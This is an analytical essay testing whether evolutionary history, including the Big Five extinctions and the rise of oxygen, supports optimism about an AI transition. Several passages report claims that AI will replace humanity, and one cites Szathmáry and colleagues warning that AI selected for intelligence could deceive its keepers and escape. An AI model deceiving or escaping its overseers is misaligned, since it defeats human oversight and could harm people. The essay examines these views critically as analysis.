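# Can evolutionary history show that a disruptive AI transition will turn out well?

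## The argument from evolutionary history and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the world so much that people are no longer its most capable thinkers. Some writers who expect this look for reassurance in the history of life. They point out that life has survived several worldwide catastrophes and that people owe their existence to some of them. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of that time but which almost every animal now breathes. Sixty-six million years ago, an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs, and mammals, most of them small until then, spread into the places the dinosaurs had left. Either event would have looked like nothing but a disaster at the time, though we now see it as a step toward our own existence. These writers reason that an upheaval caused by AI should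 look much the same to whoever looks back on it.

A careful defender of the argument from evolutionary history needs to claim only that the record should make us somewhat more hopeful about AI than we would be if we knew nothing of it. She doesn't have to claim that every upheaval ends well or that nobody gets hurt. The examples give her claim real support. According to an article in Nautilus, food webs would never have held enough energy for complex life, including humans, without the chemistry that released oxygen. The microbes responsible also did well, since their descendants still thrive.

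### Dates and definitions

Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and life had probably appeared by 3.5 billion years ago, according to The NESS, the website of a sceptics' society in New England. Good evidence of cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight and release oxygen, goes back 2.9 billion years. *How we used AI to trace the evolution of bacteria on Earth*, an article from the Queensland University of Technology, dates the rise of oxygen to around 2.4 billion years ago. Cells with a nucleus, the kind that make up all animals and plants, existed by about 1.6 billion years ago, and animals by about 600 million years ago. Our own species is roughly 300,000 years old.

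A mass extinction is the loss of a large share of species worldwide in a geologically brief period, which can still mean many thousands of years. Palaeontologists call the five largest of the last 540 million years the Big Five, and the asteroid caused the latest. All five therefore fall within about the last sixth of the history of life. Popular writers often count the rise of oxygen as another mass extinction, although microbes leave too few fossils to show how many species died out.

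The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea of major evolutionary transitions in 1995. They defined these transitions mainly as changes in how living things store and pass on information, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) recounts. Nothing in this definition requires that anything die out. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also noticed that after a transition, units that could once reproduce on their own can reproduce only as parts of something larger. The standard example is the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria, but no mitochondrion today can reproduce outside a cell. The original list had eight transitions, from the first molecules enclosed in compartments to human language.

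Any upheaval has incumbents, the organisms or people established before it, and inheritors, who exist after it and because of it. When the asteroid struck, the dinosaurs were incumbents, and humans are among the inheritors. In an AI transition, everyone now alive is an incumbent. Because an event can be good for one group and fatal to the other, a claim that an upheaval is good must specify for whom and by what measure.

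One more term comes from probability theory. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. It tells us how far the observation should move us between the two:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a geologist gives even odds to two views. On the optimistic view, 80 per cent of upheavals leave life richer in the end, and on the pessimistic view, only 40 per cent do. She picks an upheaval at random from the rocks and finds that life did become richer. This finding is twice as likely on the optimistic view (a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2), so her odds move from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, and her confidence in that view rises from 50 per cent to about 67. If a colleague had instead chosen the upheaval for her because it ended well, she would have been certain to find a good ending on either view.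 The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the same finding would give her no reason to move from 50 per cent.

### Four forms of the argument

People find comfort in evolutionary history for different reasons. In the persistence form of the argument, older kinds of life survive alongside the new. In the clearance form, destruction makes room for something better. In the direction form, AI is the next stage of a trend that evolution has followed all along. In the hindsight form, we are glad of the upheavals that produced us, so our successors will be glad of the one that produced them.

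Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher and vice-president at Google, is the best-known defender of the persistence form. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he calls the emergence of AI a major evolutionary transition. He has already extended the list of eight to include farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution. He thinks AI belongs there too because until the 2020s all complex modelling of the world happened inside brains, and machines that do such modelling will soon outnumber people. He finds the precedents encouraging because the older forms are still around for five of the original eight transitions. For example, bacteria live alongside cells with nuclei, and solitary insects alongside social ones.

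Agüera y Arcas made the point more briefly in *What Is Intelligence?*, a published conversation with the theorist Benjamin Bratton, held on stage in San Francisco. They discussed the idea that humans' time is over and something else will now take over. Agüera y Arcas disagreed with it. Bratton suggested a reason, "Because everything persists?", and Agüera y Arcas adopted the phrase. He said bacteria even gained from the arrival of more complex organisms, since every gut was a new place to live. He acknowledged that "there are die-offs" and collapses too. He thinks people who expect a new kind of entity to replace us are projecting the status fights of monkeys onto relations between species.

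Much depends on what "everything" covers. Bacteria as a group have certainly lasted, but that is little evidence about the fate of any single species, such as humanity. Agüera y Arcas himself expects recognisable humans to exist in ten thousand years, if we "don't mess up", but not in ten million. His examples also show that a group can last without its members faring well. He remarks that battery chickens are hardly big winners just because there are a lot of them. In two other examples, people who lived through a transition fared worse than those who came after. Farming let the human population grow but damaged individual farmers' health and freedom for most of ten thousand years. Industrial machinery ruined the English weavers and spinners who lived through its arrival, though he thinks technology has created far more livelihoods than it has destroyed.

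He has also made a bolder claim about the record. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, an account of a 2023 panel in Toronto, Rifat quotes him as saying that there are "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* offers an obvious candidate for such an instance. Large mammals soon disappeared when humans reached new continents, but far fewer did in Africa, where they had evolved alongside humans. Intelligence may not have been the only cause of those extinctions, but "virtually zero" looks too strong.

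It is also unclear whether AI is a major transition in the sense that would make the precedents apply. When Bratton asked how one could tell, Agüera y Arcas proposed "how big a deal it is on a planetary scale". Biologists use a narrower test. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* points out that seeming important does not make an evolutionary innovation a major transition, and recent work requires a new population of evolutionary individuals. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains what that would take. The way information passes between generations can change without creating a new unit of selection, which is something that varies, reproduces and passes its traits on to its offspring. For a person and an AI to become such a unit, children would have to inherit the AI much as they inherit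 genes. Rainey imagines a society that makes everybody carry an AI device and copies parents' algorithms onto their children's devices. Each human and AI would then compete as a pair, and selection would bind the two together. He thinks this could happen soon, and he worries about who might manipulate it.

Nobody currently inherits a chatbot in this way. So AI may well meet Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's main criterion for a major transition, a change in how information is stored and passed on, but it fails Rainey's stricter one. The difference matters to anyone seeking reassurance, since reproducing together is why a cell cannot do without its mitochondria. Agüera y Arcas argues that AI systems depend on people, wheat, cows and human culture, and have no reason to fight us for food or mates. That may be right for now, but it depends on today's technology, and we cannot infer from the history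 of mitochondria how long the dependence will last.

The clearance form appears mostly in popular writing, and not always in support of optimism. In his essay *The Virus*, the science-fiction novelist Hugh Howey describes the rise of oxygen as perhaps the most destructive thing that ever happened to life, then observes that we who benefit from it might look on the microbe responsible "as savior rather than destroyer". He predicts that self-copying code will overrun the world's computer networks, at a cost "enormous in time, money, and perhaps in lives", and that people will have to build new networks in the ruins. Howey understands why inheritors are grateful but does not want to be an incumbent, so the line about the microbe would be misleading if quoted alone as a case for welcoming upheaval.

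A more optimistic version of the argument, posted on an internet forum, borrows a parable from Daniel Quinn's novel *Ishmael*. Half a billion years ago, an anthropologist asks a jellyfish for its people's creation myth. The jellyfish is offended, because its people accept only science, and it gives an account of the universe, the planet and the first microbes that culminates in the appearance of jellyfish. The forum writer suggests that humans may be making the same mistake in seeing themselves as the culmination of evolution. The writer argues that if the asteroid had missed, dinosaurs might still be the most conscious animals on Earth, and that protecting humanity too anxiously might block the next advance. The writer would consider it a success if humans disappeared and some higher form of sentience carried on, but does not recommend trying to bring this about.

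The parable is a good one, but it does not help the case much. Quinn's joke is on a creature that takes the history of life for a ladder with itself at the top. The forum writer keeps the ladder and adds a rung. (Jellyfish, as it happens, are still here, which is a point for Agüera y Arcas.)

Richard Sutton is the clearest spokesman for the direction form of the argument. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn by trial and reward. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) says that we can view AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and that, if so, we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He gave a longer version in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his account,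 the universe began as dust, which became stars, and the stars made planets on which life could arise. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but they are now producing designed entities, which can understand their own workings and design others. Sutton counts this as one of the four great stages of the universe.

In the same interview he gave a four-part argument that AI succession, the replacement of humanity by AI as the leading form of intelligence, is inevitable, though he allows that the successors could include technologically enhanced humans. His premises were that no government or organisation can impose one view of how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepted all four.

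The four concern politics, research and power, not evolutionary history, and they would be just as strong or weak if Earth had never had a mass extinction. They also don't show that succession would be good. Sutton acknowledged in the interview that the possibilities include bad outcomes. He was less guarded in a lecture in Singapore, where he expected an "unalloyed good", according to the National University of Singapore's report, *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He argues that succession would be good as well as inevitable partly from the grand sequence of stages and partly from a low opinion of the present, which he called "pretty bad" when he spoke to Patel. Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that in the Russia of the 1900s he would have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it.

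Others hold views similar to Sutton's. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The quotation comes from Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a newspaper essay that cites a book. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier divided all of evolution into six epochs. As *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* summarises them, they begin with physics and chemistry and end with the conquest of the whole universe. Agüera y Arcas holds a milder version. He believes that living things tend to become more composite and complex, and that major transitions are arriving faster, but he does not think that humans are due to be replaced.

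Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, the two biologists whose list these writers extend, saw no such destination. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), they regarded the transitions as accidents that could easily not have happened. They thought there might never be another, but Szathmáry now fears one will happen. In April 2026 he, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels published a paper on AI systems that can evolve by natural selection. His institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, quotes him in its announcement, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, on the danger of a major transition in which such systems "replace or at least dominate humans". The three compare AI with livestock, which breeders have selected for traits that make them no harder to manage. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system deceive its keepers and escape.

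Hendrycks (2023) had similarly concluded in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection may favour AI systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for ours. The philosopher Maarten Boudry has since objected that Szathmáry and his co-authors exaggerate how close such evolution is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry* that he agrees such evolution would be a grave threat if it got out of control.

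People who know the same history well arrive at opposite forecasts. The optimists reason from how past upheavals turned out, while Hendrycks and Szathmáry's group reason from a mechanism: whatever copies itself best becomes common, in computers as in living things. The warning from the second group would still stand if past outcomes proved worthless as evidence, and it would need to be examined separately.

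The hindsight form seldom appears as a separate argument and more often sets the tone of the other three. Howey states it and then backs away from it. Sutton comes close to it when he tells Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified. He has us feeling glad in advance, instead of the inheritors looking back. But if we can choose our attitude, that attitude isn't evidence of how things will go.

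Few writers hold all four forms of the argument, and doing so would be difficult because persistence and clearance are in tension. The more completely the old life survived, the less room its destruction can have made for new life. One could answer that broad kinds of organism last while a great many species die. That position is coherent, but it offers little comfort to humans, who are a single species.

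### The premises and what would test them

The four forms, combined carefully, make a single argument that is stronger than any of them alone. Each of its seven premises needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Richer life followed the great upheavals of the past, and humans would not exist without some of them. Fossils and rocks can test this.
2. Much of the older life came through, either beside the new life or inside it. Comparative biology can test this by tracing what became of organisms that joined larger wholes.
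3. These results were no fluke, and similar upheavals would usually end in a similar way. Experiments and simulations that run evolution more than once can test this.
4. The upheavals that people are able to study are a fair sample of upheavals in general. This is a question for probability theory, and it is the one the geologist faced when her colleague did the choosing.
5. The arrival of AI resembles those upheavals in the respects that made them turn out as they did. Forecasters test such claims by comparing a new case with the record of past ones.
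6. When inheritors approve of an upheaval, their approval is good evidence that it was good. Ethics has to judge this.
7. The things that grew after past upheavals, such as the variety of species, complexity and intelligence, are the things worth caring about, or at least come along with them. This too belongs to ethics, and no fossil will settle it.

Conclusion: an upheaval that AI causes will probably turn out well.

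No single form of the argument uses all seven premises. The persistence form needs premises 2 and 5 but not premise 6. The clearance form depends heavily on premises 1, 3 and 4 and makes little use of premise 2. The direction form depends most on premise 3, and it also needs premise 7 to show that the trend is good. Premise 6 belongs to the hindsight form.

The conclusion doesn't specify for whom things will turn out well, and the premises concern different groups. Premise 1 is about inheritors, and it could be entirely true even if the incumbents died. Premise 2 is about incumbents, but only whether they lasted, so battery chickens satisfy it. A reader who moves quickly between the premises may conclude that people now alive will be both safe and better off, which neither premise implies.

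If one of the premises fails, it follows only that the forms of the argument that need it lose their support. The likelihood ratio drops towards 1, and the probability of a good outcome returns to whatever it was on other grounds. Someone who expects AI to go well because she trusts the engineers or the regulators can reject premise 4 and still expect a good outcome.

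## Fossils and rocks: who died, who survived and what followed

The first premise of the argument from evolutionary history is that richer life followed the great upheavals, and that humans would not exist without some of them. Palaeontologists study the order in which fossils appear and disappear in layers of rock, and geochemists study the chemistry of the rocks. Their evidence leaves no doubt that the catastrophes happened. Estimates of how many species died are much less exact, and the evidence that these deaths caused what came afterwards is weaker still.

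### How to count extinct species

Palaeontologists usually date the extinction of a kind of animal by the youngest rock that contains its fossils. If an unusual number of kinds disappear from the rocks at about the same time, a catastrophe may be the reason. Palaeontologists usually measure the severity of an extinction by the share of kinds living in an interval that are never found in later rocks.

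Most of the counts cover sea creatures with shells or skeletons. In an interview, *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences*, Douglas Erwin and Shuzhong Shen point out that abundant, widespread, shallow-water species dominate the marine fossil record. Researchers have tended to recognise a crisis in the sea first and then ask what was happening on land. Rare species are the hardest to count and among the most likely to die out.

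In most of this work, palaeontologists count genera, which are groups of closely related species, because fossils seldom preserve enough of an animal to tell one species from the next. They then have to estimate how many species died from the number of genera lost. Suppose every genus had four species and a catastrophe killed 80 per cent of species at random. A genus disappears only if all four of its species die, so about 41 per cent of genera would go (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). Working backwards, a palaeontologist who found that 41 per cent of genera had vanished could infer that 80 per cent of species had died. But close relatives tend to share weaknesses. If species died in whole genera at a time, the same 41 per cent of genera could vanish with a loss of only 41 per cent of species.

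Estimates that ignore this clustering are therefore too high. Stanley (2016) corrected for it in *Estimates of the magnitudes of major marine mass extinctions in earth history*, and also subtracted the species that would have gone extinct during the same time anyway. He estimated that the extinction at the end of the Permian period, the worst of the Big Five, killed about 81 per cent of marine species, rather than the usually quoted 90 to 96 per cent.

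Extinctions are also hard to date. The last known fossil of a species is almost never its last member, so a sudden extinction seems to begin earlier than it did. Gaps in the rock have the opposite effect, since animals that died out at various times can all make their last appearance at the edge of a gap and seem to have died out together. Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill (2023) describe both problems in *Forty years later*, a review of the Big Five, and note that only the most recent of the five is free of the second. Geological dating is also coarse. When David Raup and Jack Sepkoski first identified the Big Five in 1982, their time intervals averaged 7.4 million years. A typical marine species lasts about 2 million years, so about 90 per cent of species would have died out in such an interval without any catastrophe.

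The evidence for the large extinction peaks is nevertheless good. Two researchers checked Sepkoski's entries for 941 trilobite genera and found errors in 70 per cent of them, but correcting the errors barely changed the diversity curve. Two different methods of allowing for missing fossils, each applied to a different database, also produced much the same peaks. We can therefore be fairly sure when the worst extinctions happened, but much less sure what percentage died in each.

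The count of five mass extinctions is debatable. Raup and Sepkoski thought their five events stood apart from ordinary extinction, but later analyses found a continuum from the smallest losses to the largest. Marshall and colleagues think one could make a case for any number from one to a dozen. Most extinctions happened outside such events. More than 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct, and Raup estimated that the Big Five account for only about a twentieth of those losses.

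The table gives two figures for each event. The familiar estimates are of the kind that Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues (2011), in *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?*, used when they asked whether the present losses qualify as a mass extinction, with Stanley's correction for the end-Permian. The other figures come from Hoyal Cuthill, Guttenberg and Budd (2020), in *Impacts of speciation and extinction measured by an evolutionary decay clock*, who divided the fossil record into windows of a million years and counted the share of species in each window that then disappeared. The dates follow Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*

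| Extinction | Million years ago | Likely cause | Species lost, familiar estimate | Fossil species lost in one million-year window | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Ordovician | about 445 | Cooling, glaciation and changes in ocean chemistry | 86% | 59% | No agreed figure; little lasting change in ecosystems |
| Late Devonian | about 370–360 | Disputed; the spread of forests may have played a part | 75% | 42% | No agreed figure; lasting change in marine ecosystems |
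| End-Permian | 252 | Volcanic eruptions in Siberia | 81% (formerly up to 96%) | 73% | At least 5 million years for the number of species; 8–10 million or longer for ecosystems |
| End-Triassic | 201 | Volcanic eruptions where the Atlantic later opened | 80% | 47% | No agreed figure |
| End-Cretaceous | 66 | Asteroid impact | 76% | 55% | From under 300,000 years (mammals in western North America) to about 10 million (variety of bivalve shells) |

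Both sets of figures are open to doubt. Marshall and colleagues observe that if Stanley's method is right, only the end-Permian extinction killed more than 75 per cent of species, and the familiar estimates for the other four are too high. Hoyal Cuthill and her co-authors did not correct the raw record for uneven preservation or uncertain dates. By their count, an extinction 33 million years ago, with losses of 67 per cent, was worse than the one the asteroid caused, but Hatfield and colleagues judge that nothing since the asteroid has been as devastating.

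### The end-Permian extinction

About 252 million years ago, one of the largest known outpourings of lava covered much of Siberia. According to *The great catastrophe* (Wignall and Bond, 2023), researchers have found no convincing signs of an asteroid impact, and volcanism remains the main suspected cause of the extinction. The eruptions released carbon dioxide, which heated the planet and made the oceans more acidic. Warmer water holds less oxygen, and animals need more oxygen in it. Many animals probably died of heat in shallow water and of suffocation in deeper water.

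The groups that vanished entirely include the trilobites, after some 270 million years in the sea, the sea scorpions, and the two main coral groups of the time, according to Nicholls, Wignall and colleagues (2026) in *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery*. The marine extinction may have taken as little as 60,000 years. *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies* reports that the crisis on land seems to have lasted longer, about a million years in the Karoo Basin of South Africa. It also cites a count of therapsids, the wider group to which mammals belong, in which only three of the 41 genera living shortly before the extinction have been found after it. Family trees imply that a few more survived without leaving known fossils, but our own lineage still came close to dying out.

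Stanley disputes the common remark that life nearly ended at this time. He notes in the University of Hawaii at Manoa's *New study revises estimate of the greatest mass extinction* that about 90 orders and more than 220 families of marine animals survived, with a great variety of bodies and ways of living. This is good evidence for the persistence form of the argument, although an order can contain thousands of species and counts as surviving if only one of them does.

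Different parts of marine life recovered at different speeds. The number of species took at least 5 million years to return to its old level. Reefs and large top predators were back after 8 to 10 million years. The old balance between animals that swam and animals that lived on the sea floor did not return until the Late Triassic, at least 15 million years after the extinction. Conditions stayed bad for much of the early part of this period. They worsened again a few million years in, when the surface of tropical seas passed 38 °C and a new wave of extinctions struck the swimmers that had been doing best.

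Some places fared better. Fossil beds only about a million years younger than the extinction contain communities with several levels of predators and prey. Nicholls and colleagues point out that these communities had few species at the lower levels, so losing one could leave a gap. Palaeontologists call this the "skeleton crew" hypothesis, which holds that nearly every ecological role survived the extinction, but with very few species left to fill it.

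Molluscs eventually replaced brachiopods as the main shelled animals of the sea floor, more animals moved about or burrowed, and reptiles entered the sea as predators. An arms race between predators and prey may have begun at this time, and marine ecosystems became more complex. This is the best case in the fossil record for the clearance form of the argument, but the animals that benefited were descendants of those that endured millions of years of hot, oxygen-poor water.

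### The end-Cretaceous extinction

The asteroid that struck Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula 66 million years ago acted much faster. Soot, dust and sulphur compounds blocked the sun, so plants and plankton could no longer grow properly. Marshall and colleagues cite simulations in which the planet cooled by 26 °C or more and stayed below freezing for 3 to 16 years. All dinosaurs except the birds died out, as did the ammonites, shelled relatives of the squid. According to Hatfield and colleagues, no group of organisms escaped unharmed.

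That includes the mammals. Longrich, Scriberas and Wills (2016), in *Severe extinction and rapid recovery of mammals across the Cretaceous-Palaeogene boundary*, pooled published finds from western North America, covering the last 2 million years before the asteroid impact and the first 300,000 years after it. Over 93 per cent of the mammal species died out, according to the University of Bath (2016), where Longrich worked. Earlier studies found much lower figures because they used less data and so tended to miss rare species. An animal known from one or two teeth is easy to leave out of a comparison of before and after, and such animals were also the most likely to have gone extinct.

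Longrich says in Earth Magazine's *Mammals hit harder than thought by end-Cretaceous extinction* that after the extinction, mammal diversity returned to its old level and then doubled, all within 300,000 years. Different species appeared in different places, so a single site shows little of this recovery.

Mammals as a group profited from a mass extinction, and they are the standard example of one that did. But about 93% of the mammal species living in that region before the impact died out. Humanity is one species, so it is better compared with one of those species than with mammals in general.

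Other parts of the recovery took longer. Larger mammals appeared by about 700,000 years after the impact, at the same time as the first known members of the bean family, according to a report reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Did the dinosaur extinction lead to the evolution of larger mammals?* Mammals took more than 10 million years to evolve really new kinds of jaw, and so new ways of feeding. In the sea, most types of bivalve took about 10 million years to regain their former variety of shell shapes, according to *Morphological disparity across the K-Pg boundary in mollusk shells*.

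Palaeontologists disagree about whether the dinosaurs were already in decline before the asteroid hit. Fabien Condamine and his colleagues used a computer model to analyse 1,600 fossils from 247 species, Smithsonian Magazine reported. Their abstract, in PaleoSynthesis' *Dinosaur biodiversity declined before asteroid impact*, dates the start of a decline across six families to about 76 million years ago. On this view, the likely causes were a cooling climate and a fall in the variety of plant-eaters, and the asteroid killed off the dinosaurs that remained.

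More recent work makes the case for a long decline look weaker than it did a few years ago. Live Science's *Dinosaurs might still roam Earth if it weren't for the asteroid* describes a study of nearly 18 million years of fossils, according to which the decline is probably an illusion caused by poor data. In October 2025, Flynn and colleagues published new dates for a dinosaur-bearing rock formation in New Mexico. The youngest crystals they dated were 66.38 million years old, according to Science News' *Dinosaurs were thriving before the asteroid hit, new analysis suggests*, which places these dinosaurs within a few hundred thousand years of the impact. They lived in "vibrant, regionally distinct communities", according to Baylor University's *Dinosaurs in New Mexico Thrived Until the Very End, Study Shows* (2025). But one formation can't settle what was happening in Asia or South America,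 and Zanno (2025), in *Dinosaur diversity before the asteroid*, still regards the dinosaurs' vulnerability as an open question.

### Does destruction bring renewal?

Two famous recoveries are too few to establish a rule. Hoyal Cuthill and her co-authors asked whether mass extinctions generally lead to radiations, which are bursts of new species. They call this idea creative destruction and distinguish two versions of it. The weaker version is that extinctions have often made room for new species. The stronger version is that a major radiation cannot happen unless a mass extinction comes first.

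They took 1.27 million fossil finds, belonging to 171,231 species, from the Paleobiology Database, a public catalogue. A machine-learning program gave each species a random position in a space of 16 dimensions. It then drew pairs of species again and again, half of them pairs that had lived at the same time and half of them pairs that had not, and moved the points until contemporaries lay close together and strangers far apart. The distance *d* between two species gives the probability *p* that they overlapped in time:

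p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The program also learned the constant *a*, which was about 12, so two species 12 units apart have an even chance of having lived at the same time. The chance is about 98 per cent at 8 units and about 2 per cent at 16. Breaks in the cloud of points mark times when one set of species gave way to another. The sharpest break in the continuous record of the last 530 million years or so is at the end of the Permian.

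The result about renewal comes from a direct count of the species that entered and left the record in each million years, so it does not depend on this map. Among the 29 times of greatest upheaval, Hoyal Cuthill and colleagues found twelve mass extinctions (including the Big Five), fifteen "mass radiations" of similar size, and two events that were both. In the largest radiation, the Cambrian explosion about 541 million years ago, 87 per cent of the species were new and only 12 per cent disappeared. The second-largest came 358 million years ago, as plants and animals spread over the land.

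If extinctions caused radiations by emptying places for new species to fill, a large radiation should usually follow soon after a large extinction. The correlation between the two was only 0.20, and one at least that strong would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time if they were unrelated. The largest radiations generally came at times far from any mass extinction. Hoyal Cuthill and colleagues suggest that these happened when life spread into new places, such as dry land, and did not depend on extinctions to make room.

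Contrary to the usual picture, the study also found that radiations disrupt existing communities as much as extinctions do, which the three researchers call "destructive creation". Part of the effect is dilution, since new species lower the old ones' share of the total even if none of the old ones dies out. On average, it took 18.6 million years for the share of species that two dates had in common to fall to a tenth, but after the end-Permian extinction it took one million years.

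The abstract goes too far in claiming that the timing refutes "any direct causal relationship" between the largest extinctions and the largest radiations. A test that looks for radiations soon after extinctions cannot exclude a slow effect, and recovery from the end-Permian extinction took many millions of years. The radiation of 358 million years ago is also a weak example of independence, because it came just after the long Late Devonian extinction, which Hatfield and colleagues date to between 370 and 360 million years ago. As Marshall and colleagues point out, a loss spread over millions of years barely registers in one-million-year windows, so the method is likely to miss an extinction that might have helped make this radiation possible.

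There is good evidence for the weaker version of the idea. Hoyal Cuthill and colleagues themselves treat the end-Permian as an exception, because new species made up 52 per cent of the total one million years later and 61 per cent four million years after that. The mammals' 300,000-year rebound came so soon after the asteroid that it is hard to attribute to anything else. According to Discover, dinosaurs and the relatives of crocodiles spread and diversified after the end-Triassic extinction. In *Lessons from the past*, Jablonski counts promoting new diversity among the evolutionary roles of mass extinctions. After each of the Big Five, the number of kinds of animal eventually matched or exceeded its earlier level.

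Still, surviving groups do not always fill the roles that an extinction leaves empty. When the ammonites died out, their relatives the nautiloids evolved some new shell shapes but never came near the ammonites' full range. The Late Ordovician extinction was among the largest in species lost, yet marine ecosystems afterwards worked much as they had before. Some groups survived an extinction and then dwindled away over the next few million years. Extinction has sometimes cleared the way for new kinds of life, but some of the greatest diversifications happened without it. This is enough to support a modest form of premise 1, but not to show that destruction reliably leads to new kinds of life.

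### Why fossils cannot show that a catastrophe "led to us"

The other half of premise 1 is that the asteroid led to us, which means that humans would not have existed if it had missed. Fossils can't show this directly, because they come only from the world in which it hit.

They do offer some support. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for about 150 million years, and most stayed small throughout. Within a million years of the dinosaurs' disappearance, some mammals were much larger. This makes it very likely that dinosaurs had been holding them back, particularly if dinosaurs were still thriving when the asteroid struck. If Condamine is right that dinosaurs were already declining, mammals might have taken over anyway, only later.

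But the step from large mammals to humans took most of the following 66 million years. Many other things had to happen along the way, most of them too small to leave any trace. A landslide that killed one early primate and spared another may have been as necessary to our existence as the asteroid was, yet nobody concludes that landslides are good for life. Any species depends on so much of what came before it that almost every past event, pleasant or horrible, could be called necessary.

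Even if humans would not have existed without the extinction, the optimist still has to believe that the other history would have been no better than ours, so she needs to know what would have lived in it. The dinosaurs might have gone on for another 66 million years without producing anything more intelligent than a crow, or they might have produced a species able to do science. Palaeontologists have only one history to study, and it is necessarily one that left someone to study it. Finding out what usually follows a mass extinction would take many histories, or some way of running evolution more than once.

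### The Great Oxidation Event

The optimists' other favourite example is the rise of oxygen, which happened nearly 2 billion years before the first of the Big Five. All life was microscopic then and left no shells to count, so the evidence is of a different kind from that for the later extinctions.

Cyanobacteria make oxygen by splitting water, but for a long time hardly any of it stayed in the air. It reacted with iron dissolved in the sea and with volcanic gases, and the decay of dead microbes used up more. Oxygen could accumulate only when production exceeded these losses, about 500 million years after the earliest good evidence of cyanobacteria.

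Geologists date the rise of oxygen mainly by sulphur. Air without oxygen has no ozone layer, so ultraviolet light breaks up sulphur gases in a way that leaves an odd mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. This mixture ends up in rocks on the sea floor. It disappeared from new rocks once the air contained lasting oxygen, but not all at once, and the evidence from rocks between 2.5 and 2.3 billion years old is inconsistent. *Constraining the rise of oxygen with oxygen isotopes* offers an explanation for some of the inconsistency, based on sulphate minerals from Western Australia that are a little under 2.31 billion years old. They contain the odd sulphur, but their oxygen isotopes show that the sulphate formed when sulphur minerals reacted in rainwater or other fresh water. The researchers conclude that the sulphur came from older rocks that weathered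 under air that already held oxygen. They suggest that such weathering may have begun on land between 2.8 and 2.5 billion years ago, or even earlier.

The popular claim that oxygen poisoned most of the living world is chemically plausible, but no direct fossil evidence confirms it. Oxygen gives rise to highly reactive molecules that damage enzymes, and it kills many of today's anaerobes, the microbes that live without it. But few microbes of that age fossilised, and their fossils seldom show whether they used oxygen. The research behind the Queensland University of Technology's article, which combined family trees built from the genomes of bacteria with machine learning, suggests that most major groups of bacteria began as anaerobes and that many lineages within them adapted to use oxygen only after it had become common. We can't use genomes to count the lineages that failed to adapt, because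 those that died out left no living descendants to sequence.

The chemical evidence also gives little support to the claim that oxygen killed most anaerobes. Luo, Junium and colleagues (2018), in *Nitrogen fixation sustained productivity in the wake of the Palaeoproterozoic Great Oxygenation*, argue that microbes able to take nitrogen from the air kept the living world productive after oxygen rose. Anaerobes could still have suffered heavy losses while other microbes flourished, but sustained productivity does not fit a general collapse. And if oxygen came and went for a hundred million years or more before it stayed, anaerobes had a long time to adapt or retreat. Some surely died out, but the claim that most did is inferred from how oxygen affects their living relatives.

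The evidence is better for a collapse at the end of the Great Oxidation. Hodgskiss and colleagues (2019), in *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation*, studied sulphate minerals about 2 billion years old from the Belcher Islands in Hudson Bay. Such minerals hold some oxygen from the ancient air, and its isotopes depend in part on how much photosynthesis was happening at the time. The researchers calculated that the total growth of photosynthetic life had fallen by more than 80 per cent, probably because nutrients such as phosphorus had run short. The calculation relies on a model of the ancient atmosphere, so the exact figure could change. If they are right, the best-documented disaster of the period came after oxygen had been in the air for hundreds of millions of years, and its victims included the cyanobacteria that made the oxygen. Popular accounts that treat oxygen as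 a harsh but lasting improvement generally omit this collapse.

Anaerobes still live in mud, swamps, the deep Black Sea, rock far below the surface, and the guts of animals. As a group they lost the open air and the sunlit sea but kept a very large share of the planet, so they are a better example of a group that survived than of one that was wiped out.

The first animals appeared some 1.8 billion years after oxygen began to rise, and the connection between the two is uncertain. A later increase in oxygen may have set off the Cambrian explosion, but according to *Seawater barium and sulfide removal improved marine habitability for the Cambrian Explosion*, it remains unclear how. The paper proposes one route, based on black shales from South China about 521 million years old. More oxygen in the oceans would have turned poisonous hydrogen sulphide into sulphate, which would then have removed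 barium from the water. Barium is also harmful to animals. Oxygen may well have been necessary for creatures like us, but the delay was so long that it can hardly have been sufficient.

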